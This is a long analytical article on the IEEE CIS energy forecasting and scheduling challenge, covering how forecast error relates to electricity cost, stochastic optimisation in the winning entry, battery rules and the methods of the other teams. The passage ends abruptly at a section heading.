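If the error measure is poorly matched to cost, a better forecast of Building 3 on busy weekdays would lower the bill but barely improve the score. The same forecast would not lower the bill if accuracy were irrelevant, and no other error measure would predict the cost any better.

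For November, the organisers' plot suggests that the error measure was poorly matched to cost, because the correlation between error and cost is stronger for building demand than for solar output, and for MAE than for MASE. This evidence is only suggestive, since the schedulers also differed. In October, forecast accuracy itself seems to have mattered little, whichever error measure was used. A forecast could help only by keeping the peak down, and the outlier had probably set a peak that no schedule could do much about.

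MASE was still a sensible choice for the forecasting prize, and Abolghasemi and Bean agree. If the contest had averaged the twelve MAEs instead, errors on two buildings would have almost entirely determined the ranking.

But the choice also influenced how teams built their forecasts. Esmaeilbeigi and Abolghasemi trained their models on absolute error after finding that squared error gave worse results on the contest's measure. Bergmeir and colleagues point out that a team wanting to do well on both tasks could have made two forecasts, concentrating on Building 3 in the one for the schedule.

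## The first-place entry, which planned for six forecasts at once

Most of the shortlisted teams gave their optimiser a single forecast of the campus's load. Rasul Esmaeilbeigi and Mahdi Abolghasemi gave theirs six and looked for the schedule with the lowest average cost across all of them, a form of stochastic optimisation called sample average approximation. The organisers later credited this method with cutting costs by at least 2%. There are good reasons to expect averaging to help when a bill includes a peak charge, but the contest results do not show that it saved that much.

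### Forecasts trained on absolute error

*State-of-the-art predictive and prescriptive analytics for IEEE CIS 3rd Technical Challenge* (Abolghasemi and Esmaeilbeigi, 2021) describes the first-place entry, for which Abolghasemi built the forecasts and Esmaeilbeigi the optimiser. Each of the twelve building and solar series was forecast with LightGBM, a program that fits gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts time slots into groups with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the hour is after 9:00, and predicts one value for each group. Gradient boosting adds many trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

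LightGBM was about as accurate as other methods, including random forests, but much faster. The team first filled gaps in the data with the average reading for the same hour and day. This made the forecasts much worse, so they removed the missing readings instead.

For each series, the team trained one model on the calendar and daily weather, such as rainfall and maximum temperature, and another on the calendar and hourly weather, such as humidity and cloud cover. The combined forecast scored a MASE of 0.744 in November. Adding a third model that used both kinds of weather had lowered the MASE to 0.58 on the October data, but the team ran out of time to train it for the final entry. The October figure is probably optimistic, because the team also used that month to tune its models.

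The team trained all of these models to minimise absolute error, so the training took no account of the peak charge, the timetable or the batteries. The team dealt with the mismatch between forecast error and cost in the optimiser, where it used several variants of the forecast as scenarios.

### How a mean forecast hides the peak

Suppose the base load at 10:00 will be either 1,000 or 600 kW, with equal probability, and the base load at 12:00 will be 850 kW. A class that uses 100 kW has to go in one of these slots, and the higher of the two loads after it is added sets the peak charge for the month.

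The mean forecast for 10:00 is 800 kW. An optimiser that treats it as true puts the class at 10:00, for planned loads of 900 and 850 kW. The planned peak charge is 0.005 × 900², or $4,050. The actual charges are different:

| Class placed at | Planned charge with the mean forecast | Charge if the 10:00 base load is 1,000 kW | Charge if it is 600 kW | True average charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | $4,050 | $6,050 | $3,613 | $4,831 |
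| 12:00 | $4,513 | $5,000 | $4,513 | $4,756 |

An optimiser that averages the cost over both scenarios puts the class at 12:00 and saves $75 a month on average. The mean forecast underestimates the charge for both slots, by $781 at 10:00 but only $244 at 12:00. If the two errors were equal, an optimiser using the mean forecast would also choose 12:00.

A mean forecast can never overestimate the average peak. In every scenario, the peak is at least as high as the load in any particular slot. The average peak must therefore be at least as high as the average load in any slot, including the slot where that average is highest:

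`average of (highest load) ≥ highest of (average loads)`

With the class at 10:00, the peak is 1,100 kW in one scenario and 850 kW in the other, so the average peak is 975 kW. The load averaged across the two scenarios peaks at only 900 kW. These two values are equal only if the same slot has the highest load in every scenario.

Squaring the peak increases the error. With the class at 12:00, the peak is 1,000 or 950 kW, which also averages 975 kW. The two placements have the same average peak, so a linear peak charge would cost the same for both. Under the squared charge, the spread matters too:

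`average of peak² = (average peak)² + variance of the peak`

The peak is 125 kW above or below its average if the class is at 10:00, and 25 kW if it is at 12:00. This spread adds $78 to the average charge with the 10:00 class and $3 with the 12:00 class, which accounts for the $75 difference.

Training on absolute error would not solve this problem. Any forecast for 10:00 between 600 and 1,000 kW has the same expected absolute error, 200 kW, but the optimiser chooses 10:00 if the forecast is below 850 kW and 12:00 if it is above. A single forecast could therefore produce the cheaper schedule, but absolute error gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 900 kW to 800 kW.

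### One schedule and six peaks

The team applied the same idea to all the activities and both batteries. Each scenario s was a full month of forecast net load. With Pₜₛ as the campus's total load in slot t under scenario s, and eₜ as the electricity price, the optimiser minimised:

`⅙ · Σₛ [ Σₜ (0.25 · Pₜₛ · eₜ ÷ 1000) + 0.005 · (maxₜ Pₜₛ)² ] − Σ (value − penalty if outside office hours)`

The total load combines the forecast with the schedule:

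`Pₜₛ = forecast net loadₜₛ + activity loadₜ + battery loadₜ`

The activity and battery loads have no s because all six scenarios share one schedule. That schedule sets when each activity starts, which one-off activities run, and when each battery charges or discharges. The optimiser keeps a separate total load and monthly peak for each scenario. The payments for one-off activities are outside the average because they are the same in every scenario.

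Because the prices are known, the six forecasts can affect the schedule only through the six peaks. If putting a class in a particular slot raises the peak under two forecasts and leaves it unchanged under the other four, the optimiser adds the two increases and divides by six.

Using six scenarios multiplies the number of load variables by six, to 17,280 for November's 2,880 slots. It adds no scheduling decisions, so the problem grows much less than it would if each forecast had its own timetable.

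According to Bergmeir and colleagues, the contest's committee called the entry "reproducible and solid, although classic" and criticised some of the manual choices in the forecasting. One advantage of the method is that the same forecasts can be used with a different tariff. If the university's peak charge doubled, the team could change one number in the optimiser without retraining its models.

### Six forecasts are not six random samples

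Sample average approximation normally starts from a probability distribution. Abolghasemi's (2022) review of the field, *The intersection of machine learning with forecasting and optimisation*, explains that it replaces the true distribution with an estimate based on samples. In the two-slot example, the scenarios are the two loads that can occur, with their true probabilities.

The winning team's six scenarios were predictions from similar models. They show how much the models' predictions differed, which may be much less than the uncertainty about the load. Suppose six models predict between 760 and 840 kW for the 10:00 slot, because each has learned to predict a load near the middle of the possible range. Then 10:00 is the best slot for the class in all six scenarios, so averaging over them gives the same poor choice as the mean forecast.

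Even six random samples from the true distribution would be too few to capture unlikely outcomes reliably. If a very high load had a one-in-ten chance of occurring, there would be a 53% chance that none of the six samples included it.

The six forecasts may still have helped. Models trained on different weather data can predict the highest load on different days, and a schedule that works well across all the forecasts is less likely to depend on one model's mistake. But this only protects the campus against choosing the wrong model, not against a spike that none of the models predicted.

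### How the team made the squared peak linear

Solvers usually handle mixed-integer programs more easily when the objective and constraints are linear, but the peak charge contains a square. The team's solution was to list every possible peak in whole kilowatts and calculate the squares in advance. Each possible peak i has a variable λᵢ, which is 1 if the actual peak, rounded up, is i kW and 0 otherwise. For each scenario, the charge is then:

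`peak charge = 0.005 · Σ (i² · λᵢ)`

For this to work, the λ variables must add up to at most 1, and the sum of i · λᵢ must be at least the load in every slot. Since each i² is a fixed number, the formula contains no squared variables.

With a peak of 949.3 kW, λ₉₅₀ would be 1 and the charge would be $4,512.50. The exact charge is $4,505.85, so rounding up adds almost $7.

The team let the λ variables take fractional values, which made the solver much faster. This also made the charge more accurate, although fractions usually make a scheduling model less realistic. For a peak of 949.3 kW, the solver sets λ₉₄₉ to 0.7 and λ₉₅₀ to 0.3, which gives the exact charge to within a cent. It could reach the same peak by combining 900 and 1,000 kW, but that would cost about $12 more because the charge rises with the square of the peak. Since the solver is minimising cost, it uses the two nearest values.

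This approximation is more accurate than the team suggests by calling it reasonable, since the error is never more than about a tenth of a cent per scenario. Any important shortfall in the schedules must therefore have come from the timetable and the batteries.

### Solving activities and batteries in stages

The team also reduced the number of decisions. Recurring classes have the same times every week, so the model scheduled them only for the first week and copied those times to the others. For rooms, it checked only that enough small and large ones were free in each slot. A separate step assigned the actual rooms later, so the solver did not have to compare timetables that differed only in which of two identical rooms a class used.

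The remaining problem was too large to solve all at once in a reasonable time. Esmaeilbeigi's program included twelve methods that fixed some decisions while Gurobi optimised the rest. The default method had two versions, depending on whether the team already had a good schedule.

Without a starting schedule, the program first placed the activities as if there were no batteries. It left out one-off activities that would incur a penalty and let activities start only in every second time slot, which roughly halved the number of possible start times. It then kept most of this timetable fixed and used the batteries to reduce the peaks.

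Starting from an initial schedule, the program planned the activities and battery use together, allowing the batteries to run at partial power. It then fixed the activities and looked for a battery plan that followed the contest's rules, which did not allow partial power.

Working in stages saves time but can miss the best combination. For example, the first stage might choose a timetable with a four-hour peak because that stage lets Battery 1 supply half its power throughout. Under the actual rules, the battery can supply full power for only two hours in total, so some of those slots get no battery power. By then the program has fixed the activities and can't move a class to compensate.

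Abolghasemi and Esmaeilbeigi report an optimality gap of nearly 2.5% in the planned cost under the team's forecasts. Closing that gap would not necessarily have reduced the actual cost by the same amount, because the actual loads differed from the forecasts.

### Did averaging save at least 2%?

Bergmeir and colleagues write in the abstract of their published paper that the winning method "achieved at least a 2% reduction in energy costs compared to deterministic approaches". Deterministic approaches plan with one forecast as if it were true. The winning schedules cost $6,748, or 2.0%, less than Bean's, the cheapest based on a single forecast.

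The figure therefore describes the leaderboard correctly, but it is not a good estimate of what averaging saved, and "at least" makes it sound like a cautious one. Bean used different forecasts, a different timetabling method and different battery rules. Any of these could have made his schedules more expensive or hidden a larger benefit from averaging.

The lead is also smaller than the team's optimality gap of about $8,200. It averages $675 across the ten instances. A site would save about that much by lowering its monthly peak from 1,000 to 930 kW, which a better timetable could achieve with the same forecasts.

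EVERGi also planned with a single forecast, but it made the mistake of not using both batteries. If it had used both, its entry would have cost less than Bean's, and the winners' lead over the best single-forecast entry would have been even smaller than 2%.

Planning for several scenarios was not enough to produce a cheap schedule either. The only other shortlisted entry that did this minimised the worst-case cost, and its schedule was the most expensive of the seven.

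### The team's two submissions

The winners reported two of their November submissions:

| | MASE | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier submission | 0.84 | $337,625 |
| Final submission | 0.74 | $328,359 |

The contest counted only each team's last valid submission. If the team had stopped after its earlier submission, Bean's schedules would have been the cheapest by $2,518, and readers could have taken the leaderboard as evidence that planning with a single forecast was better. Abolghasemi and Esmaeilbeigi give the number of scenarios only for the final submission, so the earlier one may have used fewer.

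They interpret the improvement as a sign that accuracy and cost are related, since an 11% lower MASE came with an almost 3% lower cost, but they warn that the optimality gap makes this uncertain.

Another problem with the comparison is that the cost might have fallen even if the forecasts had stayed the same. For the final submission, the solver started from the earlier schedules and improved them. The team also kept refining its scheduling methods during the contest, and the organisers' record of the best cost over time shows that at least a week passed between the two submissions.

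### Later tests of averaging

Chen, Chiong and Li (2025), in *A prescriptive tree-based model for energy-efficient room scheduling*, compared averaging with single forecasts on artificial timetables and real Monash loads. In one experiment, their scenarios were past load patterns, with no adjustment for the weather. They varied the weight of a linear peak charge and measured regret as a percentage of the best possible cost:

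| Weight of the peak charge | Averaging over past loads | Single forecast from a decision tree | Single forecast from a random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45% | 0.27% | 1.56% |
| 0.1 | 0.61% | 0.55% | 1.94% |
| 5 | 3.16% | 16.86% | 26.11% |
| 50 | 19.91% | 41.72% | 56.45% |

A weight of 5 makes the peak charge about as important as the energy cost. At that weight and above, averaging did much better than either single forecast, although it ignored the weather. The random forest had higher regret than the decision tree at every weight, even though its forecast error was lower.

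These results support the argument from the two-slot example, but the exact percentages may not be reliable because the paper gives different figures elsewhere. For what appears to be the same setting with a weight of 0.1, it reports regrets of 14.58% for averaging and 38.36% for the decision tree.

Chen and colleagues then built an approach like the winners', using six LightGBM forecasts as scenarios, and compared it with a single random-forest forecast on the contest's ten November instances. The six-forecast approach had lower regret in only three of the ten. Its mean regret was 16.6%, against 10.8% for the single forecast.

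This is evidence that averaging does not always help, but it does not isolate the effect of averaging either. The researchers trained the random forest on extra data to make it more accurate, so the single forecast may have been better than the six. They also used a linear peak charge, which removes the part of the benefit that comes from squaring the peak.

The different kinds of scenario may help explain why averaging did well in the first experiment and poorly in the second. Past loads contain real spikes at different times, while six forecasts from similar models may all smooth out the same spike.

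### A comparison that would isolate the effect

The fairest test would run the optimiser twice on the winning team's six forecasts. The first run would use a single series, the average of the six forecasts in each time slot. The second would keep the six as separate scenarios and minimise the average cost across them. Both runs would use the same constraints, starting schedules and solver settings, and the researchers would calculate the cost of each schedule from the actual loads.

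Specialists in stochastic optimisation call the average saving from the second approach the value of the stochastic solution. In the two-slot example it is $75, or about 1.6% of the peak charge. A comparison with each of the six forecasts alone would also show whether any benefit came from averaging costs or only from avoiding the worst forecast.

Both runs would need an optimality gap well below the effect being measured. A gap of 0.2% would be small enough to detect a 2% saving, but 2.5% would be too large. Giving both runs the same computing time might be unfair, because the six-scenario version is larger and could stop further from its best solution.

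Abolghasemi and Bean later ran many forecasts through the same scheduler, which removed the differences between teams' scheduling methods. But they gave it one forecast at a time, so they tested the effect of the forecast and not of averaging.

The test would also need more than one month of loads. In the two-slot example, putting the class at 12:00 saves $1,050 if the load at 10:00 turns out high, but costs $900 more if it is low. The choice with the lower average cost is therefore more expensive half the time. All ten contest instances used the same November loads, so even a controlled comparison on them could favour the method that is worse on average.

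## The other six shortlisted entries

Richard Bean, who came second, planned with a single forecast and used simple battery rules to limit the damage when the forecast was wrong. The other five teams handled forecast errors in their own ways.

### Bean's forecast

Bean used a quantile regression forest. An ordinary random forest trains many decision trees, each on a random sample of past data, and averages their predictions. A quantile regression forest also keeps the past readings that the trees group with the slot being forecast. These readings let it estimate any quantile of the load, such as the level the load has a 90% chance of staying below.

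Bean chose the median, which suits a contest scored by MASE because the median minimises absolute error. But the median does not depend on how high the highest readings are, and a single very high reading could set the month's peak charge.

Because teams had the actual November weather, Bean could use cloud cover from three hours before each slot to three hours after it. He trained the solar and building series together, and extended each series' training data further back until the error began to rise. For Buildings 4 and 5, neither the weather nor the calendar helped, so he predicted a constant load.

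He tested every change on the October data and kept those that lowered the error. His final MASE was lower for October than for November. Some of that difference probably comes from tuning on a single month, which the contest's committee listed as a weakness.

The first stage of Bean's scheduling did not use the forecast. A mixed-integer program spread the classes over office hours to keep the peak load from classes alone as low as possible. Bean concentrated on the peak because he had noticed that the cost of energy varied little between timetables. In the second stage, the solver used the forecast to move activities and schedule the batteries.

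### Five rules for the batteries

Bean had previously designed battery schedules for a maker of solar inverters, where he never let a battery charge in peak hours. For the contest he compared five rules, which range from ignoring the forecast to trusting it completely:

| Rule | What the optimiser may do |
|---|---|
| Conservative | Choose the timetable with the lowest activity load, using a flat or naive forecast |
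| Forced discharge | Never charge in office hours, and always have at least one battery discharging then |
| No forced discharge | Never charge in office hours, but choose when to discharge |
| Liberal | Charge in office hours, if activities and charging together stay within the month's highest activity load |
| Very liberal | Charge at any time |

Forced discharge is possible because Battery 1 lasts two hours and Battery 2 lasts seven, so they can cover an eight-hour working day if they run one after the other. Bean hoped it would protect against an unexpectedly high peak load.

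Bean planned October with each rule, then calculated the cost under the actual loads. The liberal and very liberal rules had the lowest planned costs, but their actual costs were higher. He used no forced discharge for November because it had the lowest actual cost, $396,060 over the ten instances, compared with $396,264 for forced discharge.

The $204 difference between these two rules is only 0.05% of the bill, too little to show that one is better. The more useful result is that comparing only the solver's planned costs would have meant choosing the wrong rules and letting the batteries charge in office hours.

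### How an optimiser seeks out forecast errors

Charging both batteries adds almost 160 kW to the campus load. Suppose the planned peak is 1,500 kW and the forecast load for one cheap slot in office hours is 1,340 kW. The solver can schedule both batteries to charge then without raising the planned peak. If electricity is $50 per megawatt-hour cheaper in that slot than at the next best time, this saves about $2.

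If the forecast is 100 kW too low, the actual load in that slot reaches almost 1,600 kW, and the peak charge rises by about $1,500. If it is 100 kW too high, the solver charges the batteries at another time and the campus loses the $2 saving. An optimiser that treats the forecast as certain will always risk the higher peak charge to save $2, because its planned cost doesn't account for that risk.

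The optimiser is also more likely to choose a slot whose forecast is too low. Suppose four slots have the same true load, and each forecast is independently equally likely to be 50 kW too high or 50 kW too low. An optimiser looking for the lowest load will choose an underestimated slot unless all four forecasts are too high, which happens one time in 16. The forecasts are right on average, but the forecast for the chosen slot is on average 44 kW too low.

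Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It gets worse when there are more slots to choose from. A more powerful solver does not fix it, because a more thorough search is better at finding slots that are wrongly forecast to be quiet. Banning charging in office hours removes many of these slots. Bean recognised that the ban would be a mistake with a perfect forecast, because the very liberal rule would then be the best.

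Timetabling has the same problem. To lower the planned peak, a solver moves activities out of the busiest slots until many slots have almost the same planned load. The actual peak can then occur in whichever of these slots has the load that the forecast underestimated most.

Steffen Limmer and Nils Einecke, of the Honda Research Institute in Germany, saw this in their own schedules. In the schedule they plotted, the planned peaks were similar on every working day of the four full weeks. The daily peaks differed under the actual loads, and the highest fell on 11 November in all ten instances.

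For one small instance, Limmer and Einecke also compared their schedule with one that the same optimiser made using the actual loads:

| | Planned cost with the forecast | Actual cost of that schedule | Cost when planned with actual loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak charge | $6,588 | $14,549 | $10,842 |
| Energy | $17,870 | $21,262 | $21,237 |
| One-off payments | $59 | $59 | $619 |
| Total | $24,399 | $35,752 | $31,460 |

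The schedule cost $11,353 more than planned. About $7,000 of this was because the true loads were higher than forecast; even the schedule made with the true loads cost $31,460. The remaining $4,292, or 12% of the actual bill, is approximately the regret. Most of it came from the peak, which was 1,706 kW instead of 1,473 kW. The energy costs of the two schedules differed by only $25.

The optimiser's curse only partly explains the underestimate. Campus load also rose unexpectedly in November, and a flaw made the Honda forecast too low even before the optimiser used it.

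### Four ways of relying less on the forecast

Honda's team forecast building demand with a simple median. The forecast for 10:00 on a Monday, for example, was the median of the readings at 10:00 on the previous eight Mondays. Limmer and Einecke doubted that a more complex model could learn much from the data, since most of it predated the pandemic. A median also has no settings that could be overfitted to one month's data.

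The flaw was that the program predicted a load of zero when all eight readings were missing. Using older readings in these cases would have reduced the MAE of the net load forecast from 102 to 96 kW. The winners' forecast had an MAE of 82 kW.

Honda's schedules still came third on cost, helped by an efficient optimiser. It scheduled the recurring classes first, then the batteries, then the one-off activities. For the classes, Limmer and Einecke replaced the squared peak charge with a charge of $1,000 per kilowatt. Under the actual charge, an extra kilowatt at a peak of 1,500 kW costs about $15, so the replacement in effect made lowering the peak the solver's first priority.

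FRESNO, a team from the University of Adelaide, capped the peak of the planned load and minimised the energy cost under that cap (Yuan, Dinh and colleagues, 2021, *Optimal activity and battery scheduling algorithm using load and solar generation forecasts*). To set the cap, the solver first looked for the lowest possible peak while allowing fractional decisions. A real timetable might not achieve a peak this low, so the team raised the figure by 10% for small instances and 15% for large ones.

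A later paper by the team, Pipada Sunil Kumar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal activity and battery scheduling algorithm using load and solar generation forecasts*, gives the cap as:

`0 ≤ Pₜ ≤ β · lowest peak from the first step`

Here Pₜ is the planned load in slot t, and β is the multiplier, such as 1.15. A higher β makes the problem faster to solve but allows a more expensive peak. If the first step gives a peak of 1,000 kW, the cap is 1,150 kW, and the peak charge can be as high as $6,613 instead of $5,000. The second step minimises a cost that excludes the peak charge, so keeping the peak below the cap brings no saving in that step.

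Yuan and colleagues considered this method robust because their forecasts with MASEs of 1.00 and 1.87 gave similar "objective values". That term usually means the solver's planned cost, which does not include the added cost caused by forecast errors. If that is what they meant, the similarity is weak evidence of robustness. They may instead have meant the actual costs on the final leaderboard, but they give no figures.

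A better argument for the cap is that if a forecast is too low by the same amount in every slot, the timetable with the lowest planned peak also has the lowest actual peak. FRESNO's method therefore needs the forecast to get the pattern of busy and quiet slots right, but not the overall level. It has no special protection against one badly underestimated slot.

QSZU-PolyU, a team based in Shenzhen, used local search instead of a commercial solver to schedule both the batteries and the timetable. Local search may avoid some slots that look quiet only because of forecast errors, but it can also miss real savings. It also gives no optimality gap, so the team could not tell how much cheaper the best schedule might be.

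The team based its accurate net load forecast partly on the total electricity demand of the state of Victoria, which Bergmeir and colleagues say the organisers had unintentionally provided alongside the price data. Not every team knew it was available. Victoria's actual demand in November would have helped predict a rise in campus load, but someone planning in advance would have only a forecast of that demand.

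Akylas Stratigakos, from Mines Paris, used robust optimisation. He made a high and a low scenario from the 90% and 10% quantiles of demand in Building 3, the largest building, and minimised the worst-case cost over the two.

The low scenario can't have had much effect. For the same schedule, a higher load in every slot raises the peak, and it also raises the energy cost unless negative prices dominate the month. The high scenario is therefore almost always the worst case, so the method amounts to planning with a single, deliberately high forecast.

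That can still be useful. If demand is much less certain at 10:00 than at 15:00, the high scenario adds more load at 10:00, and the optimiser moves activities to the afternoon. But adding the same margin to every slot would barely change the timetable. And even if the quantiles are accurate, demand in Building 3 exceeds the high scenario in a tenth of slots, or about 288 times in November.

Stratigakos had the most expensive schedules of the seven, but robust planning wasn't necessarily the cause. He had limited time and an ordinary computer, and he prioritised the optimiser over the forecast. His program repeatedly picked ten classes and five one-off activities at random and improved their times, keeping everything else fixed except the batteries. This is a practical way to handle a large timetable, but the result can be much worse than the best possible timetable.

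### EVERGi's missing battery

The EVERGi team, from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, built its timetables with evolutionary algorithms, which start with a set of possible timetables and repeatedly create new ones from the cheapest. The program then tried moving each activity in turn to other times. Finally, Gurobi scheduled the batteries.

A programming error left one battery idle, which kept the entry from coming second on cost. Ruddick, Genov and colleagues (2022) report in *Evolutionary scheduling of university activities based on consumption forecasts* that the same method cost $332,741 with both batteries, instead of $340,726. The error added almost $8,000, more than the gap between first and second place. Checking that both batteries were in use would have helped the team more than many improvements to its forecast.

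The corrected schedules had a planned cost of $253,692, but the actual bill was 31% higher. Ruddick and colleagues blame the forecast, which was too low during working hours. They had tuned it on October data, before the load rose.

### Did computing power matter more than forecasting?

The strongest evidence for something like Bean's view, that solvers and computing power mattered more than forecasting skill, comes from the costs that Limmer and Einecke give for the winning schedules and for a rerun of their own method:

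| Total over ten instances | Winning entry | Honda rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Peak charges | $130,400 | $129,800 |
| Energy | $213,700 | $210,600 |
| One-off payments | $15,700 | $1,900 |
| Total cost | $328,400 | $338,500 |

The winners forecast the net load more accurately and planned for six scenarios, yet their peak charges were slightly higher than Honda's. Their whole advantage came from the one-off activities. They scheduled at least 94 of the 100 in every large instance, while Honda scheduled between 6 and 30.

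Ruddick and colleagues thought using six forecasts was the winners' main advantage. These figures make that unlikely, at least in the comparison with Honda, because better protection against forecast errors should have lowered their peak charges.

The one-off activities probably explain the winners' lead over Bean too. He considered them only during office hours, which made the problem easier to solve, and included them in just two of his ten final schedules. His bill for energy and peak charges was over $5,000 lower than the winners', even if he earned as much from those two schedules as they did. The difference is partly due to the electricity used by the winners' extra activities.

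Bean and FRESNO both gave up much of the income from one-off activities to simplify the problem. FRESNO estimated that these activities could earn about $16,000 at most and left them out, while the winners collected nearly that much. Some of the activities could be scheduled without incurring a penalty or raising the peak. The contest period ended with a Monday and part of a Tuesday after the last full week of classes, and Honda and EVERGi both used those days for one-off activities.

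So scheduling mattered a great deal, but good schedules did not depend only on computing power. Ruddick and colleagues ran their corrected method on a laptop in about 14 hours, and the resulting schedules cost $335,137. Bean's schedules, computed on a university cluster, cost $335,107. QSZU-PolyU used no commercial solver, but its schedules cost less than those of two teams that used Gurobi.

The way a team formulated the problem for its solver could matter more than the computer it used. Limmer and Einecke tested several formulations on six instances, with the same forecast, computer and 15-minute limit. Optimising everything at once with the squared peak charge gave an average planned cost of $25,474. Their three-stage version with the simpler peak charge cut this by 7%, to $23,567. These are planned costs, and Bean's battery tests show that a schedule with a lower planned cost can have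 a higher actual cost.

Honda's small instance provides evidence against Bean's view. Perfect knowledge of the loads lowered the actual cost by $4,292. With the original forecast and a time limit of three hours instead of 15 minutes, the cost fell by only $1,303. This is a single instance, and no team could have made a perfect forecast, but it shows that forecast errors were expensive.

Both findings can be true. Honda, EVERGi and the winners all underestimated the rise in load in November, so similar errors raised all their costs. A cost that every team shares does not affect the ranking. Bean was probably right that forecasting skill did little to separate the leading teams, but forecast errors added substantially to the total bill, which a university running its own schedule would care about.

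### Why one month cannot settle whether robust planning pays

Robust planning works like insurance. Suppose a cautious schedule costs $300 more than an ordinary one in nine months out of ten, but saves $4,000 in the tenth, when the load is unexpectedly high. It saves $130 a month on average, but a one-month test has a 90% chance of making it look like a loss. A test would have to last 29 months to have a 95% chance of including at least one high-load month.

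The contest's ten instances do not make up for this. They share one month of building loads, so they are close to a single observation repeated ten times.

November 2020 should have favoured caution, because the load was higher than several teams expected. Stratigakos's cost was still high, but this is limited evidence against robust planning. His forecast, optimiser and computing resources also differed from those of the other teams, and he did not submit a second set of November schedules made with an ordinary forecast. He had compared the two approaches on October data, where the large outlier hid much of the difference.

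Bergmeir and colleagues also conclude that it is difficult to know whether planning for the worst case helped, and they expect any benefit to appear in the long run. As with averaging, a fair test would need to run the same optimiser with and without worst-case planning, over many months of loads. It would also need to compare the robust schedule with one based on a forecast raised by 5% or 10%. If the two schedules cost about the same, the university could get the benefit of worst-case planning by raising its forecast instead.

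## Nineteen forecasts through one scheduler

Every team in the contest had its own forecast and its own scheduling method, so the leaderboard could not separate their effects. Abolghasemi and Bean's 2022 study kept the scheduler the same and changed only the forecast.

They used Bean's contest scheduler, including its ban on charging during office hours, on one small instance without the one-off activities. The scheduler takes the month's electricity prices and a forecast of the net load. Each run took a week on 11 processor cores.

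Eight of the nineteen forecasts came from forecasting models, six from shortlisted contest entries and two from later work. Another was the true net load, which no forecaster could have known in advance. The other ten were the true net load raised or lowered by 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50% in every time slot.

| Forecast given to the scheduler | MAE of the net load | Actual cost of the schedule |
|---|---|---|
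| Later LightGBM model | 59 kW | $34,216, the lowest of the eight models |
| Bean | 78 kW | Slightly more than with the two later models |
| QSZU-PolyU | 68 kW | More than with Bean's forecast |
| Esmaeilbeigi and Abolghasemi | 82 kW | More than with Bean's forecast |
| True load, 10% too high or too low | 56 kW | |
| True load, 50% too low | 279 kW | $34,204 |
| All ten scaled versions of the true load | 56 to 279 kW | Below $34,216 in nine of ten |

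When the true load is scaled, the MAE is proportional to the percentage change, so a 50% change gives 279 kW and a 10% change gives 56 kW. The best model forecast therefore had about the same MAE as the true load with a 10% error in every slot. Halving the true load gave an MAE almost five times the model's, yet led to a slightly cheaper schedule.

The study's text says Bean's forecast led to the cheapest schedule of all the models, but its table shows slightly lower costs for two later models. Bean's does rank first among the contest entries. The leaderboard left open whether the winning team's forecast would have produced a cheaper schedule than Bean's, and with this scheduler it would not have. QSZU-PolyU's forecast had a lower MAE than Bean's but led to a more expensive schedule, even with the same scheduling method.

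Small differences in cost mean little because the solver stopped with optimality gaps of 3 to 10%. On a bill of about $34,000, a 3% gap is roughly $1,000. The halved load beat the best model by $12, which is effectively a tie and surprising for such a large forecast error.

The effect of the unfinished searches can be checked by calculating the planned cost of each of the nineteen schedules under each of the nineteen forecasts, which takes only arithmetic. If the schedule made with forecast A has a lower planned cost under forecast B than B's own schedule, the solver failed to find a better schedule for B. This check would not find every missed schedule, but it would show whether a difference between two forecasts could be due to the solver.

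### The correlation of 0.90

Abolghasemi and Bean report a linear correlation of 0.90 between MAE and cost across the eight model forecasts and the perfect forecast. Such a correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, so this one seems to show that accuracy matters a great deal.

Without the perfect forecast, the correlation falls to about 0.6, a value calculated here from the published figures and not reported in the study. The share of the variation in cost that a straight line accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, falls from 81% to 37%. With only eight forecasts, the usual 95% confidence interval for the lower correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, a range compatible with almost no relationship or a very strong one.

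A single outlier can produce a high correlation. Suppose eight forecasts have MAEs of 70 or 90 kW and costs of $34,500 or $35,500, with two forecasts for each combination. The correlation between MAE and cost is zero. Adding a perfect forecast, with an MAE of zero and a cost of $32,000, raises it to 0.84.

The perfect forecast led to a much cheaper schedule than the models' forecasts did, so forecast errors were expensive, as they were in Honda's comparison on another small instance. But an organisation choosing a forecasting model has to compare imperfect forecasts with each other, and the relevant figure for that choice is 0.6.

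Including the scaled forecasts would weaken the relationship much more, because most of them have a larger MAE but a lower cost than the best model.

### Why scaling did so little harm

Scaling the load does not change how the slots rank from lowest to highest. The scheduler mainly has to put classes in the slots with the lowest load, and a forecast of half the true load in every slot identifies them as well as the true load does.

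*Peak Forecasting for Battery-based Energy Optimizations in Campus Microgrids* (2020) treats predicting the hours of highest demand as a different task from predicting the whole load series. The simplest way to predict those hours is to sort a load forecast and take the hours with the highest values. With this method, a forecast with small errors could still miss some of the peak hours, while one that multiplied the true load by any positive constant would find them all.

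Scaling does affect the schedule, though, because the scheduler adds the classes and batteries at their normal size. If s is the scaling factor, the planned load in slot t is:

`s · net loadₜ + added loadₜ = s · (net loadₜ + added loadₜ ÷ s)`

When the scheduler compares peaks, this is equivalent to using the true net load and dividing every class and battery size by s. If the forecast is 50% too high, a 30 kW class counts as 20 kW, and the scheduler puts too many classes in the quiet slots. If the forecast is 50% too low, the same class counts as 60 kW, and the scheduler puts too few there.

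Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, prove a similar result for batteries that trade electricity. Doubling all the forecast prices leads to the same schedule as halving the fees and wear costs of trading. Adding the same amount to every price has even less effect. For a battery that ends the day with as much energy as it had at the start, it matters only because some energy is lost in storage. They split the forecast error into its daily average, the level error, and what remains in each slot, the shape error. Their limit on regret is:

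`regret ≤ |level error| · (1 − efficiency) · |difference in energy charged| + Σ |shape errorₜ| · |difference in energy tradedₜ|`

For a battery with an efficiency of 85%, a level error of $20 per megawatt-hour adds at most $3 to the cost for each megawatt-hour by which charging differs between the forecast-based schedule and the best schedule. The limit on the cost of a shape error is not reduced in this way.

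Monash had known prices and an unknown load, so this formula does not apply directly, but the peak charge has a similar property. Adding 100 kW to the forecast for every slot raises the planned peak of every schedule by 100 kW, so the schedule with the lowest peak stays the same. Because the charge depends on the square of the peak, the higher forecast makes each extra kilowatt of peak look more expensive, and the scheduler may accept a slightly higher energy bill to avoid it. Bean found that energy costs varied little between timetables, which limits how much that mistake can add to the bill.

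### Order is not quite enough

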